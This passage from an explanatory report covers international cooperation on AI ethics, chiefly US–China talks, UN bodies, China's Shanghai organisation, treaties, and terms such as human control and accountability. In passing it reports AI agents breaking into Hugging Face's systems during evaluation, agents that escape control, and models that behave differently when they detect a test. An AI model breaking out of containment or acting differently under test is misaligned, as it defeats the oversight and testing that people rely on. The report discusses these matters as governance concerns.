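# International cooperation between major powers on AI ethics, human control and accountability for harm

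## Which states are talking about AI ethics, and how binding can the results be?

In international cooperation on AI ethics, governments try to agree on what artificial intelligence should never do, which decisions people must keep for themselves, and who is accountable when a system causes harm. Much of this cooperation is between states that are also competing to build the technology. The United States and China hold direct talks, and governments also meet at the United Nations, in older bodies such as UNESCO and the G20, and, since July 2026, in a new organisation that China founded in Shanghai. So far, the talks have produced many statements but few legal duties.

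### Why one country's law may not be enough

A government can regulate much of AI alone. It can decide whether its own police may use face recognition, or on what terms a foreign company may sell hiring software in the country. The case for international rules therefore rests on a narrower set of problems that domestic law handles badly.

AI systems and their failures cross borders. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded that a local failure of this kind could spread across national boundaries, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The panel did not predict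 a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people would keep control of more capable systems.

Rivalry makes the problem harder. Suppose the United States and China each consider holding back agents that can find weaknesses in computer networks. Both would be safer if both held back, but a government that does so alone takes on all the disadvantages and gains little, because the other side's agents are still at work. Each therefore waits. But a rule that neither would adopt alone may suit both if they adopt it together and each believes the other is following it.

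Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials began to worry after the American company Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. They feared that US firms would build such tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real reason to support a shared protocol on misuse and crisis communication. But China also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, so she expects it to write guardrails and speed up deployment at the same time.

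### The major powers and what they want

The United States and China have the most influence on AI worldwide, followed by the European Union (counted here as one actor), Russia, India, the United Kingdom and Japan.

The United States wants its companies to keep their lead and partner countries to build on American technology. It has told the United Nations that it rejects centralised international control of AI. It is still willing to deal directly with China on particular dangers. The two presidents agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

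China wants AI that stays safe and controllable, under rules that let each state choose its own path of development, a doctrine it calls digital sovereignty. It also wants the support of developing countries. President Xi Jinping offered them 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

The European Union wants binding AI law based on individual rights, and it already has such a law, the AI Act of 2024. It also favours international treaties based on those rights, and in September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

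The other powers are harder to group. Russia has joined China's new organisation, the United Kingdom started the series of AI summits in 2023, India hosted the 2026 summit, and Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to launch voluntary principles for AI developers. Many smaller states care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. In an interview carried in English by Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, Xue Lan, head of the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that perhaps only China and the United States can now build the largest models. He sees room for other countries to apply them.

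### The forums

Diplomats call talks between officials Track I and talks between experts or former officials Track II. Track II participants have no authority to commit their governments.

| Forum | Who belongs | Who stays out | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China talks (Track I) | The two governments | Everyone else | Readouts, channels for contact |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members; companies, academics and civil society also attend | Open to every member, though the United States opposes UN governance of AI | Discussion, no binding rules |
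| UN scientific panel | 40 experts acting in a personal capacity | Governments have no seats | Assessments of evidence |
| UNESCO | Nearly all states, including China, Russia and India | The United States, from the end of December 2026; Israel | Recommendations |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; outsiders may join its AI convention | China; Russia, expelled in 2022 | Treaties |
| G20 | 19 states, the European Union and the African Union; all the major powers | Most smaller states | Leaders' declarations |
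| AI summits | Whoever the host invites, usually including the United States, China and the European Union | Russia was absent from the first; the United States and United Kingdom did not sign the Paris declaration of 2025 | Declarations, company pledges |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 states, among them China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan | The United States and the European Union | Joint projects, training, technical standards |
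| Track II talks | Experts and former officials | Anyone able to commit a government | Ideas, personal contacts |

The UN General Assembly set up both the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel in a resolution of August 2025. Governments, companies, academics and civil society met in Geneva for the first Dialogue in July 2026 and had two days to discuss how to regulate AI, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). Participants in the Dialogue discuss rules but do not vote on them.

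The panel's task is to tell governments what the evidence shows, much as the UN's climate panel does, without recommending particular laws. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Days before the Geneva meeting, the panel published a preliminary report covering seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel noted that governments need evidence to make good rules but may miss their chance if they wait until it is conclusive.

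The UN's AI panel has no power to command, so it depends on its credibility, which is in some dispute. The United States voted against the panel's forty members when the General Assembly approved them in February 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose work it assesses. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues more generally in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need science that is alert to political realities, scientists need freedom from political influence, and institutions that lose this balance lose their authority. The American objection and the complaint about donors are quite different, so satisfying one critic would do little to satisfy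 the other.

China's organisation is newer still. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review reported that the founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Cameroon. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by mid-August 38 countries had signed. The organisation's main functions include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice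 from the RCC, the communications body of the post-Soviet states.

Observers disagree about whether the Shanghai body competes with the United Nations. China Economic Review called it a push to shape global governance outside the UN system. Xue Lan calls this a misconception and says the UN supplies legitimacy while the Shanghai body turns ideas into practical work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which fits Xue's account better. The US government has still treated the organisation as a rival camp. In August it was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both sides, according to ChinaTechNews.com staff (2026), in *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

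Meanwhile the United States has been leaving older institutions. It quit the UN Human Rights Council in February 2025 over what it called anti-American bias, according to UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026). In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international organisations, according to ifeng's *“美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), a Chinese news report that also lists UNESCO and the World Health Organization among the announced exits. The United States formally remains a member of UNESCO until its departure takes effect on 31 December 2026. In September it also left a Council of Europe anti-corruption group, as ABC News' *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (2026) reports. That exit leaves its signature on the Council's AI convention in place, but gives little reason to expect ratification soon.

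Unofficial "Track II" talks matter most when officials are not speaking. R. David Edelman, a guest on Brookings' 2026 podcast episode *From Geneva*, has spent seven years in one such US–China dialogue on AI and national security. Participants can test ideas there without either government having to defend them.

### How far each kind of promise binds

Most of what these forums produce is soft law, meaning written commitments that no court can enforce. Some soft-law commitments are stronger than others, and some promises do not even qualify as soft law.

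The weakest kind of result is a minister's remark. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Legislators and journalists can hold a minister to such a remark, but it usually creates no legal obligation that another government could invoke. In one exception, in 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to public statements by its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the Court looked for a clear intention to take on a legal duty, and a television interview about what two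 leaders said to each other falls well short of showing one.

A readout, one government's published summary of a meeting, is somewhat firmer because officials have drafted and approved it. It shows what that government is willing to state officially, but it does not commit the other side, which usually publishes its own version and may leave the point out. If a government acts against its readout, its counterpart can do little more than quote the text back.

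The states that issue a joint declaration negotiate a single wording, so none of them can later deny having accepted it. The declaration usually creates a political duty, which means each state should act as it said it would and the others can protest if it does not. But it is legally binding if the states meant to create legal obligations. For example, the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, on the future of Hong Kong, is a treaty registered with the United Nations.

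Resolutions of the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, are recommendations on almost everything except the UN's own budget and internal affairs. Any member can complain when another ignores one, and the consequence, as Xue Lan puts it, is moral condemnation. The Security Council can pass decisions that bind every member, but the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and France each hold a veto, so any of them can block a binding decision on AI. An Assembly resolution involves more states than a joint declaration, but it is debatable whether it carries more weight. Two rivals may take a text they both negotiated more seriously than one that either of them voted against.

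Of these forms, only a treaty is meant to create legal duties, and it takes effect in stages. The UN treaty on protecting the high seas is an example, with dates from the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. States could sign it from September 2023 to signal that they were willing to ratify. Ratification is a state's formal consent to the treaty and often needs a vote in parliament. The treaty reached the required 60 ratifications in September 2025 and entered into force 120 days later, in January 2026. Only then did it bind the states that had ratified. A state that has signed but not ratified has a much lighter duty, to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

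The two AI treaties look more modest against this timetable. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed the Council of Europe convention, which was negotiated by 57 countries and protects the human rights of people affected by AI (Invezz, *US, Britain, and EU sign first international AI treaty for responsible development*, 2024). Signing did not bind them to its rules. China was the first state to ratify the agreement on the Shanghai organisation, but the body was still being set up, according to a Xinhua report of 9 November (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

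An agreement's legal form is also a poor guide to how much it requires of its members. The aims that China's foreign ministry published for the Shanghai agreement concern cooperation and healthy development, and none of them restricts what members' AI systems may do. A government could be a member in good standing without changing anything at home, whereas a non-binding declaration that ruled out even one use of AI would require more of it.

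If a state breaks a treaty, the other parties can first complain through diplomacy or whatever procedure the treaty provides. Taking the case to the International Court of Justice requires the consent of both sides, and the United States, China and Russia do not accept the Court's general jurisdiction. Most treaties let a state leave after giving notice.

### Six terms that are easy to confuse

The wording of a promise can matter as much as its form. Official texts often list human agency, human control and human oversight together, though each requires something different.

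- **Human agency** is people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. A doctor who reads the system's advice, weighs it and reaches her own view has kept her agency. One who has stopped thinking about the advice has lost some of it, even if every button still works.
- **Human control** is the power to decide, stop or reverse what the system does, with enough time and information to use that power. A nurse has control if she can see why the pump is about to raise a dose and can cancel it before the drug flows.
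- **Human oversight** is weaker. A supervisor who watches forty pumps on a screen and can step in has oversight, but she does not decide each dose.

The differences become serious for critical decisions, where an error would be grave or irreversible, such as using force or taking away someone's liberty. Xue Lan says humanity must keep "ultimate control" of AI systems. Bessent used the word "involved", which arguably describes even a person who switches a weapon on in the morning and makes no further decisions about what it does that day.

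A second group of terms concerns what happens after something goes wrong. Suppose a border agency's autonomous drone strays into a neighbouring country and destroys a farmer's barn.

- **Accountability** is the duty of an identifiable person, company or state to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. The head of the agency has to tell parliament why the drone was flying there, and may lose his job.
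- **Liability** is a legal duty to compensate for harm. If the drone's software was defective, a court may order the manufacturer to pay for the barn.
- **State responsibility** is the body of international law on when a state has committed a wrong and must make it good. The agency belongs to the state, so the neighbouring government can demand that the flights stop and that the state repair the damage.

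The manufacturer might pay the farmer in full while the two governments are still arguing about the border.

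## What have the United States and China agreed so far?

US and Chinese officials have held two sessions on AI that both sides acknowledge, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have also discussed AI at summits. Through these talks, the two governments have agreed on a standing dialogue, a plan for a channel to warn each other about AI incidents, and a 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Officials describe several other points as agreed, but these appear in only one side's account.

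### The single session in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The White House said the talks were meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems. The Chinese summary listed an AI dialogue among several other contacts between the two countries. The first session took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

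Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American delegation, while a diplomat responsible for relations with North America spoke for China. The Americans had said in advance that they would not bargain over their export controls. Afterwards they said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for global rules. Both sides called the discussion constructive, but they issued no joint text.

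Officials later spoke of a second round of talks but never held one. Neither government has fully explained why, though the readouts suggest that part of the reason was that the Americans wanted to discuss dangerous uses of AI and the Chinese wanted to discuss chips. The delegations had also not set themselves any task that required another meeting. Then Biden's party lost the November 2024 election, and the new administration had little reason to revive his project. The one substantive agreement of the period was between the two presidents, who said in Lima, also in November 2024, that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

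### How AI came back through the trade talks

The next official session came 28 months after Geneva. By then, President Trump's meetings with Xi had put AI back on the agenda. The first meeting of 2026 was in Beijing in May, where Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He said the aim was to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminal gangs and terrorist groups.

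The two rival governments can easily share the aim of keeping strong AI models from criminals because it limits neither of them. Carrying it out would be harder. Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download, whereas the leading American companies mostly run theirs on their own servers and can block users. A serious effort would therefore probably require more of China's industry than of America's.

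The presidents signed no new deals in Beijing, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). New friction arose in late July, when the Trump administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters (devices that connect solar panels to the grid) as threats to national security.

On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to the United States, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for an eighth round of trade talks. Bessent told reporters that the two sides had focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). The Chinese account was more reserved. The Xinhua report behind China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has only one sentence on AI, at the end.

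Four days later, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, but diplomats and security officials ran those, while economic officials ran this session.

Putting AI into the trade talks has an advantage. Bessent and He meet regularly and answer to their presidents, so discussing AI no longer depends on assembling a special delegation. But AI is now discussed alongside tariffs and chip exports. If the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue may end too, and either side may be tempted to swap a safety promise for a commercial concession. Officials who work on liability or human rights also have no obvious role in the talks.

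The day after the New York session, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI safety incidents. He added that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI's risks and how to communicate about them (ifeng, *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026). Sing Tao's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the Shenzhen talks are meant to reach a common view of major risks, such as agents that escape control.

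A more detailed Chinese agenda came from Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told its writers that time had been very short, so the two countries would take up specific problems in November. The article, reposted as Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed three subjects:

- a common scale for grading AI risks, starting with what counts as a major risk and which behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control;
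- rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines and consequences for a government that fails to report;
- a broader discussion in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

These are proposals from a commentator with good access, and the American side has not publicly adopted them as an agenda.

### Washington: one deal in two versions

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit late on the last evening, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the AI passages from both texts, which match almost clause for clause.

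| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
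| Terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement |

Only the last row contains a real contradiction. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides would use Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout and doesn't mention a change of name.

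The difference could cause trouble if the two governments ever draft a common text. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, and an ordinary AI accident need not involve one. A lawyer reading "SI incidents" in that sense might conclude that the channel covers only the most extreme cases. This reading is unlikely for now, since China agreed, in its own wording, to a channel for AI incidents in general.

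The phrase "risks and benefits" appears in both versions and suits both governments, because it lets the Americans discuss dangerous systems without accepting that AI needs more regulation and lets the Chinese raise access to technology. China has been open about its interest in the benefits. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported China's response to the deal two days later.

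The AI items that the two governments announced do not include human control. Xi had urged safeguards at the White House to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com staff (2026) later recalled in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* that Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The presidents ended the summit with a forum for discussing limits on AI, but had not agreed on whether they wanted any.

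CBS News judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The analysts it consulted still thought the steps were important, because the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen: what each side says about human control

By November, the wording of US statements had moved closer to Xi's. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said the dialogue had begun at Trump's direction.

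Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The American account below comes from remarks by Trump and Bessent there and afterwards, and the Chinese one from Xinhua's readout.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI | AI should always remain under human control |
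| Limits on AI | Some guardrails, at least at a minimal level, are a good thing | The two countries should coordinate against AI's risks |
| Global rules | Trump opposes them | No mention |
| Cooperation on "super intelligence" | Part of the new dialogue | Trump called for more of it |

Both accounts include the general idea that people should stay in charge, but Xi spoke of all AI while Bessent spoke of military decisions. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC humans should be involved in "any" military decision the technology makes, but said in the same sentence that it should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. The second condition would leave room for it to act autonomously in minor ones.

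The American and Chinese accounts also differ on whether there was an agreement. Bessent described the military point as an agreement between the presidents. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) attributes to Xi alone the statement that the two countries "should" ensure human control. The same report uses "the two sides agreed" for a plan to build a more stable relationship. Chinese officials choose such verbs carefully, so the safest reading is that Xi asked for human control and that China has not publicly recorded Trump's consent.

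Xinhua's readout has two English versions, which translate Xi's warning about AI differently. In the version on the Chinese government's website, Xi warns of "safety risks". In a longer version, republished as Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he warns of "security risks". Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. In English, safety usually concerns systems that fail or behave in ways their makers did not intend, while security concerns people who attack or misuse them. The choice of translation could therefore lead an American official to prepare for a meeting about runaway agents or for one about hackers.

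Only the longer version includes Trump's call for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". Xinhua used Trump's term when reporting his remarks and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's. This casts further doubt on the White House's claim in September that both sides had adopted Trump's term.

According to B.T.'s *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026), a Danish report, Trump told NBC News that he and Xi considered guardrails a positive thing, at least at a minimal level, and, when asked what "minimal" meant, answered that they had not got into definitions. On the same day he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He objected that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects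 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Both remarks fit the American preference for dealing with China directly.

### Did the November exchange take place?

Both governments promised to hold another exchange under the new dialogue by the end of November. As of 6 December 2026, no public record of that exchange has come to light.

The public evidence about the talks is suggestive but limited. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks had yet to take place. On 24 November, five days after the summit, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as set for that month, in an editors' photo caption to legal scholar Gilad Abiri's essay *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI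 dialogue discuss next?") (2026).

Officials may have discussed AI on the sidelines in Shenzhen, as Bessent had said in September they would, and the two governments may count that as the promised exchange. They may also have met privately or missed the date. China's commerce ministry announced the New York session within four days, so a formal second round might have received similar publicity, but governments sometimes keep technical talks quiet, and the lack of an announcement does not prove that nobody met.

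Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne's report suggests they will have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, which may leave little time for AI.

### Which of the four matters have been on the agenda?

Human control has received the most attention. Xi raised it at both autumn summits, and Bessent included it among the subjects he expected the two sides to exchange practices on. Neither government has published a definition, so the phrase "human judgment firmly in command" may turn out to be as open to interpretation as Bessent's word "involved".

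Shared principles are on the agenda only in outline. The presidents apparently agree that some minimum guardrails would be good, but they have not said publicly what those should be. The exchange on testing that Bessent described might help indirectly. To compare tests, officials have to say what a model must not do, and if both sides test for the same dangers, they have part of a common standard without having debated values.

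The published agenda does not cover responsibility for harm. The incident channel is meant to let one government warn the other, not to decide who must explain the damage or pay for it. The closest proposal is Yuyuan Tantian's suggestion that a government should face consequences if it fails to report an incident. Abiri has proposed that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That would also help with accountability, since a court or regulator could then judge a company's conduct against an agreed duty.

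No official account of the talks mentions the question of what legally distinguishes a human from a machine. Yuyuan Tantian raises a related problem, warning that deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic recordings of people, could damage trust in society. Discussing deepfakes could lead officials to ask whether people have a right to know when they are dealing with a machine, but so far deepfakes are only a commentator's example.

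### Should the two governments be talking at all?

Supporters of the talks point to dangers that neither country can keep out alone. If an AI agent escaped from a test in California and began probing a Chinese port's computers, for example, Chinese officials might mistake the accident for an attack and respond accordingly. Bessent gave this kind of mistake as a reason for the dialogue, which he said should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Supporters also value what each government learns about the other, such as which failures its officials fear most and who has the authority to act on a warning. Even the Geneva talks were somewhat useful in this way, because they showed the Americans how closely Beijing connects AI safety with access to chips.

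Sceptics answer that each side would learn from the other, that the country with the better systems has more to reveal, and that even a safety test can reveal sensitive information. For example, testing whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus requires questions that separate real expertise from common knowledge, and a list of those questions is a guide to the hard steps. Supporters reply that the two sides can compare methods and keep the questions secret. Officials could discuss how long to test a model, or how to check whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, without sharing the model or anything dangerous. I find nothing in the public record to suggest that either side has offered more than this.

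Bessent argues that the United States can talk to China without losing ground because it is ahead. He told CNBC in May that the dialogue was going well because America was "in the lead". There is some sense in this, since a government that is ahead can hold back a little without falling behind, and its rival has a reason to listen. But this does little to reassure China, because a country in second place may suspect that any shared limit will keep it there. And if the talks depend on the US lead, American support for them could fade as China catches up, when both sides would have more dangerous systems to discuss.

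China's main complaint is about American export controls on chips. Its officials ask how the United States can seek China's cooperation on safety while trying to slow its industry, and they raised this formally in Geneva. The United States replies that the controls protect national security and are a separate matter. Bessent said in November that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. He also played down the effect of the controls, saying that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence because it was building its own.

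In November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI. This suggests that the complaint is serious but does not stop China from talking, though China may offer less than it would without the controls.

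Another objection is that the talks give leaders credit for responsibility but change nothing. There is a good deal of evidence for this. No further talks followed Geneva for more than two years, the presidents skipped definitions in Shenzhen, and there is no public record of the November exchange. Defenders reply that early talks between rivals rarely produce rules, and that officials who already know each other will do better in a crisis. That defense is reasonable for a new dialogue but weakens with each round. A fair test for the next round would be whether the two sides can agree on what counts as a serious incident, which Berkowitz noted was unclear in September.

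Some sceptics go further and expect bad faith. They point out that China has used dialogue as leverage before, suspending nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese sceptics suspect that Washington invokes safety to justify holding China back. Supporters on both sides can answer that talking does not require trust. A government can attend a meeting, learn what it can and keep its defences in place, so it loses little if the other side proves insincere. It takes on more risk only when it gives something up in return for a promise.

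Other critics want the talks to cover more. They argue that governments discuss runaway agents and hackers because these threaten governments, while nobody in a meeting between a treasury secretary and a vice-premier represents people whom a faulty system has wrongly refused a loan or identified as criminals. In their view, an agenda limited to security lets both states present themselves as responsible without examining their own use of AI on citizens.

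The usual defense of a narrow agenda, that no broader one would survive, is persuasive for surveillance but much less so for liability. If the Americans raised surveillance in Xinjiang, or the Chinese raised racial bias in American policing, the other side would probably take it as an attack on its political system and end the meeting. But both countries have courts that award compensation for defective products, and neither has to approve of the other's politics to discuss who should pay when an exported AI system injures someone. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough for either government to put that question on the agenda without renegotiating anything.

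## Which ethical principles do the major powers already share?

The US and Chinese governments accepted several lists of ethical principles for AI long before the current talks, though Trump and Xi have not said publicly which limits on AI they would accept. The lists overlap most on fairness, privacy, transparency and some form of human oversight, and all seven major powers endorsed these in the G20's AI principles of 2019. There is less agreement on what people can do when a system has wronged them. Some of the shared terms also have different meanings in US, Chinese and EU law.

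### What governments have accepted

The table compares eight texts that groups of states have accepted and one that China issued alone.

| Text | Who accepted it, and when | Legal force | Dignity and fairness | Transparency and oversight | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 193 states, November 2021 | Soft law | Inviolable dignity of every person; non-discrimination | Both | States should investigate harm and redress it |
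| OECD AI principles | OECD members and some others, May 2019; revised 2024 | Soft law | Dignity, fairness, equality | Transparency; human agency and oversight | People can challenge a system's output |
| G20 AI principles | All G20 members, June 2019 | Soft law | Same as the OECD's | Transparency; "capacity for human determination" | People can challenge an outcome |
| General Assembly resolution led by the United States | UN members, without a vote, March 2024 | Recommendation | Human rights; non-discrimination | Notice, explanation, human oversight | Redress, "where appropriate" |
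| General Assembly resolution led by China | UN members, without a vote, July 2024 | Recommendation | Fair access for developing countries | General references | None for individuals |
| Council of Europe convention | Open for signature since September 2024; signatories include the EU, US, UK and Japan | Treaty, binding on states that ratify | Duty to respect dignity, autonomy and equality | Duty to ensure both | Duty to provide remedies |
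| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | China, October 2023 | Policy statement | Human well-being; no bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender | Explainable AI, always under human control | None for individuals |
| New Delhi summit declaration | More than 80 states, including the US and China, February 2026 | Soft law | Wide access to AI's benefits | "Trustworthy" AI, in general terms | Nothing specific |
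| Human Rights Council resolution 63/15 | The Council, without a vote, October 2026 | Recommendation | Dignity and agency "central"; non-discrimination | Transparency, explainability, "meaningful human oversight" | "Access to effective remedies" |

The G20 principles are the best evidence for a shared ethical baseline, because every major power accepted the same wording. The G20 took them from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, and kept a phrase about respecting "human rights and democratic values". China and Russia endorsed that phrase, though they probably would not have chosen it themselves.

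UNESCO's members agreed on more specific principles. *A Role for the Human Rights Council*, by Luxembourg's Permanent Mission in Geneva, counts 193 states that adopted the Recommendation by acclamation. They agreed that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their general behaviour). In passing, they also opposed giving AI legal personality or leaving life-and-death decisions to it. China accepted these principles although it ran the world's largest network of surveillance cameras. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

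The two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024 show what the United States and China each wanted most. Mishra (2024), in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, reports that more than 120 states, including China, backed the American resolution. Its drafters asked governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The Chinese resolution, which the United States supported, is mainly about training, equipment and access for developing countries. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* describes the two resolutions as complementary. Both cover only civilian uses of AI.

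A resolution can be adopted without a vote even when some governments disagree with it. In July 2023 the Human Rights Council adopted a resolution calling for AI-supported decisions to be adequately explainable. No country requested a vote, but China and India formally disassociated themselves from the consensus, according to The Star's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* (2023). Governments do this when they dislike a text but don't want to be seen trying to defeat it.

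The Council returned to the subject on 6 October 2026 with resolution 63/15. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the law professor Yuval Shany calls it the first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. Thirteen states from four UN regions co-sponsored it. In its 23 operative paragraphs, the Council confirms that international law applies to AI from design to use, asks states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules, and allows for differences in national circumstances. The preamble adds requests that matter to poorer countries, including technology transfer and access to open models.

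The texts differ most on remedies. Shany's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* lists accountability and responsibility among the principles of the Council of Europe's convention, and a separate article of the convention requires its parties to make remedies available. However, the convention excludes national defence and lets governments leave out activities that protect national security. China's initiative has the strongest wording on human control in the table, but a person harmed by an AI system could not use it to make a claim. China followed it in July 2025 with an action plan, which is mostly about infrastructure, standards and help for developing countries.

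### What the two governments ask for at home

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese and American documents meant for domestic use. It leaves out international declarations because a government may tell foreign audiences one thing and its own companies another. The 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, were collected in April 2024 and include regulations, technical standards, draft laws by scholars and papers from AI companies.

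Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and extracted 430 passages, labelling each by the risk or governance method it concerned. Two of the authors then separately graded how far the countries agreed on each topic and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They graded agreement as strong if most of the passages agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most passages differed.

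| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
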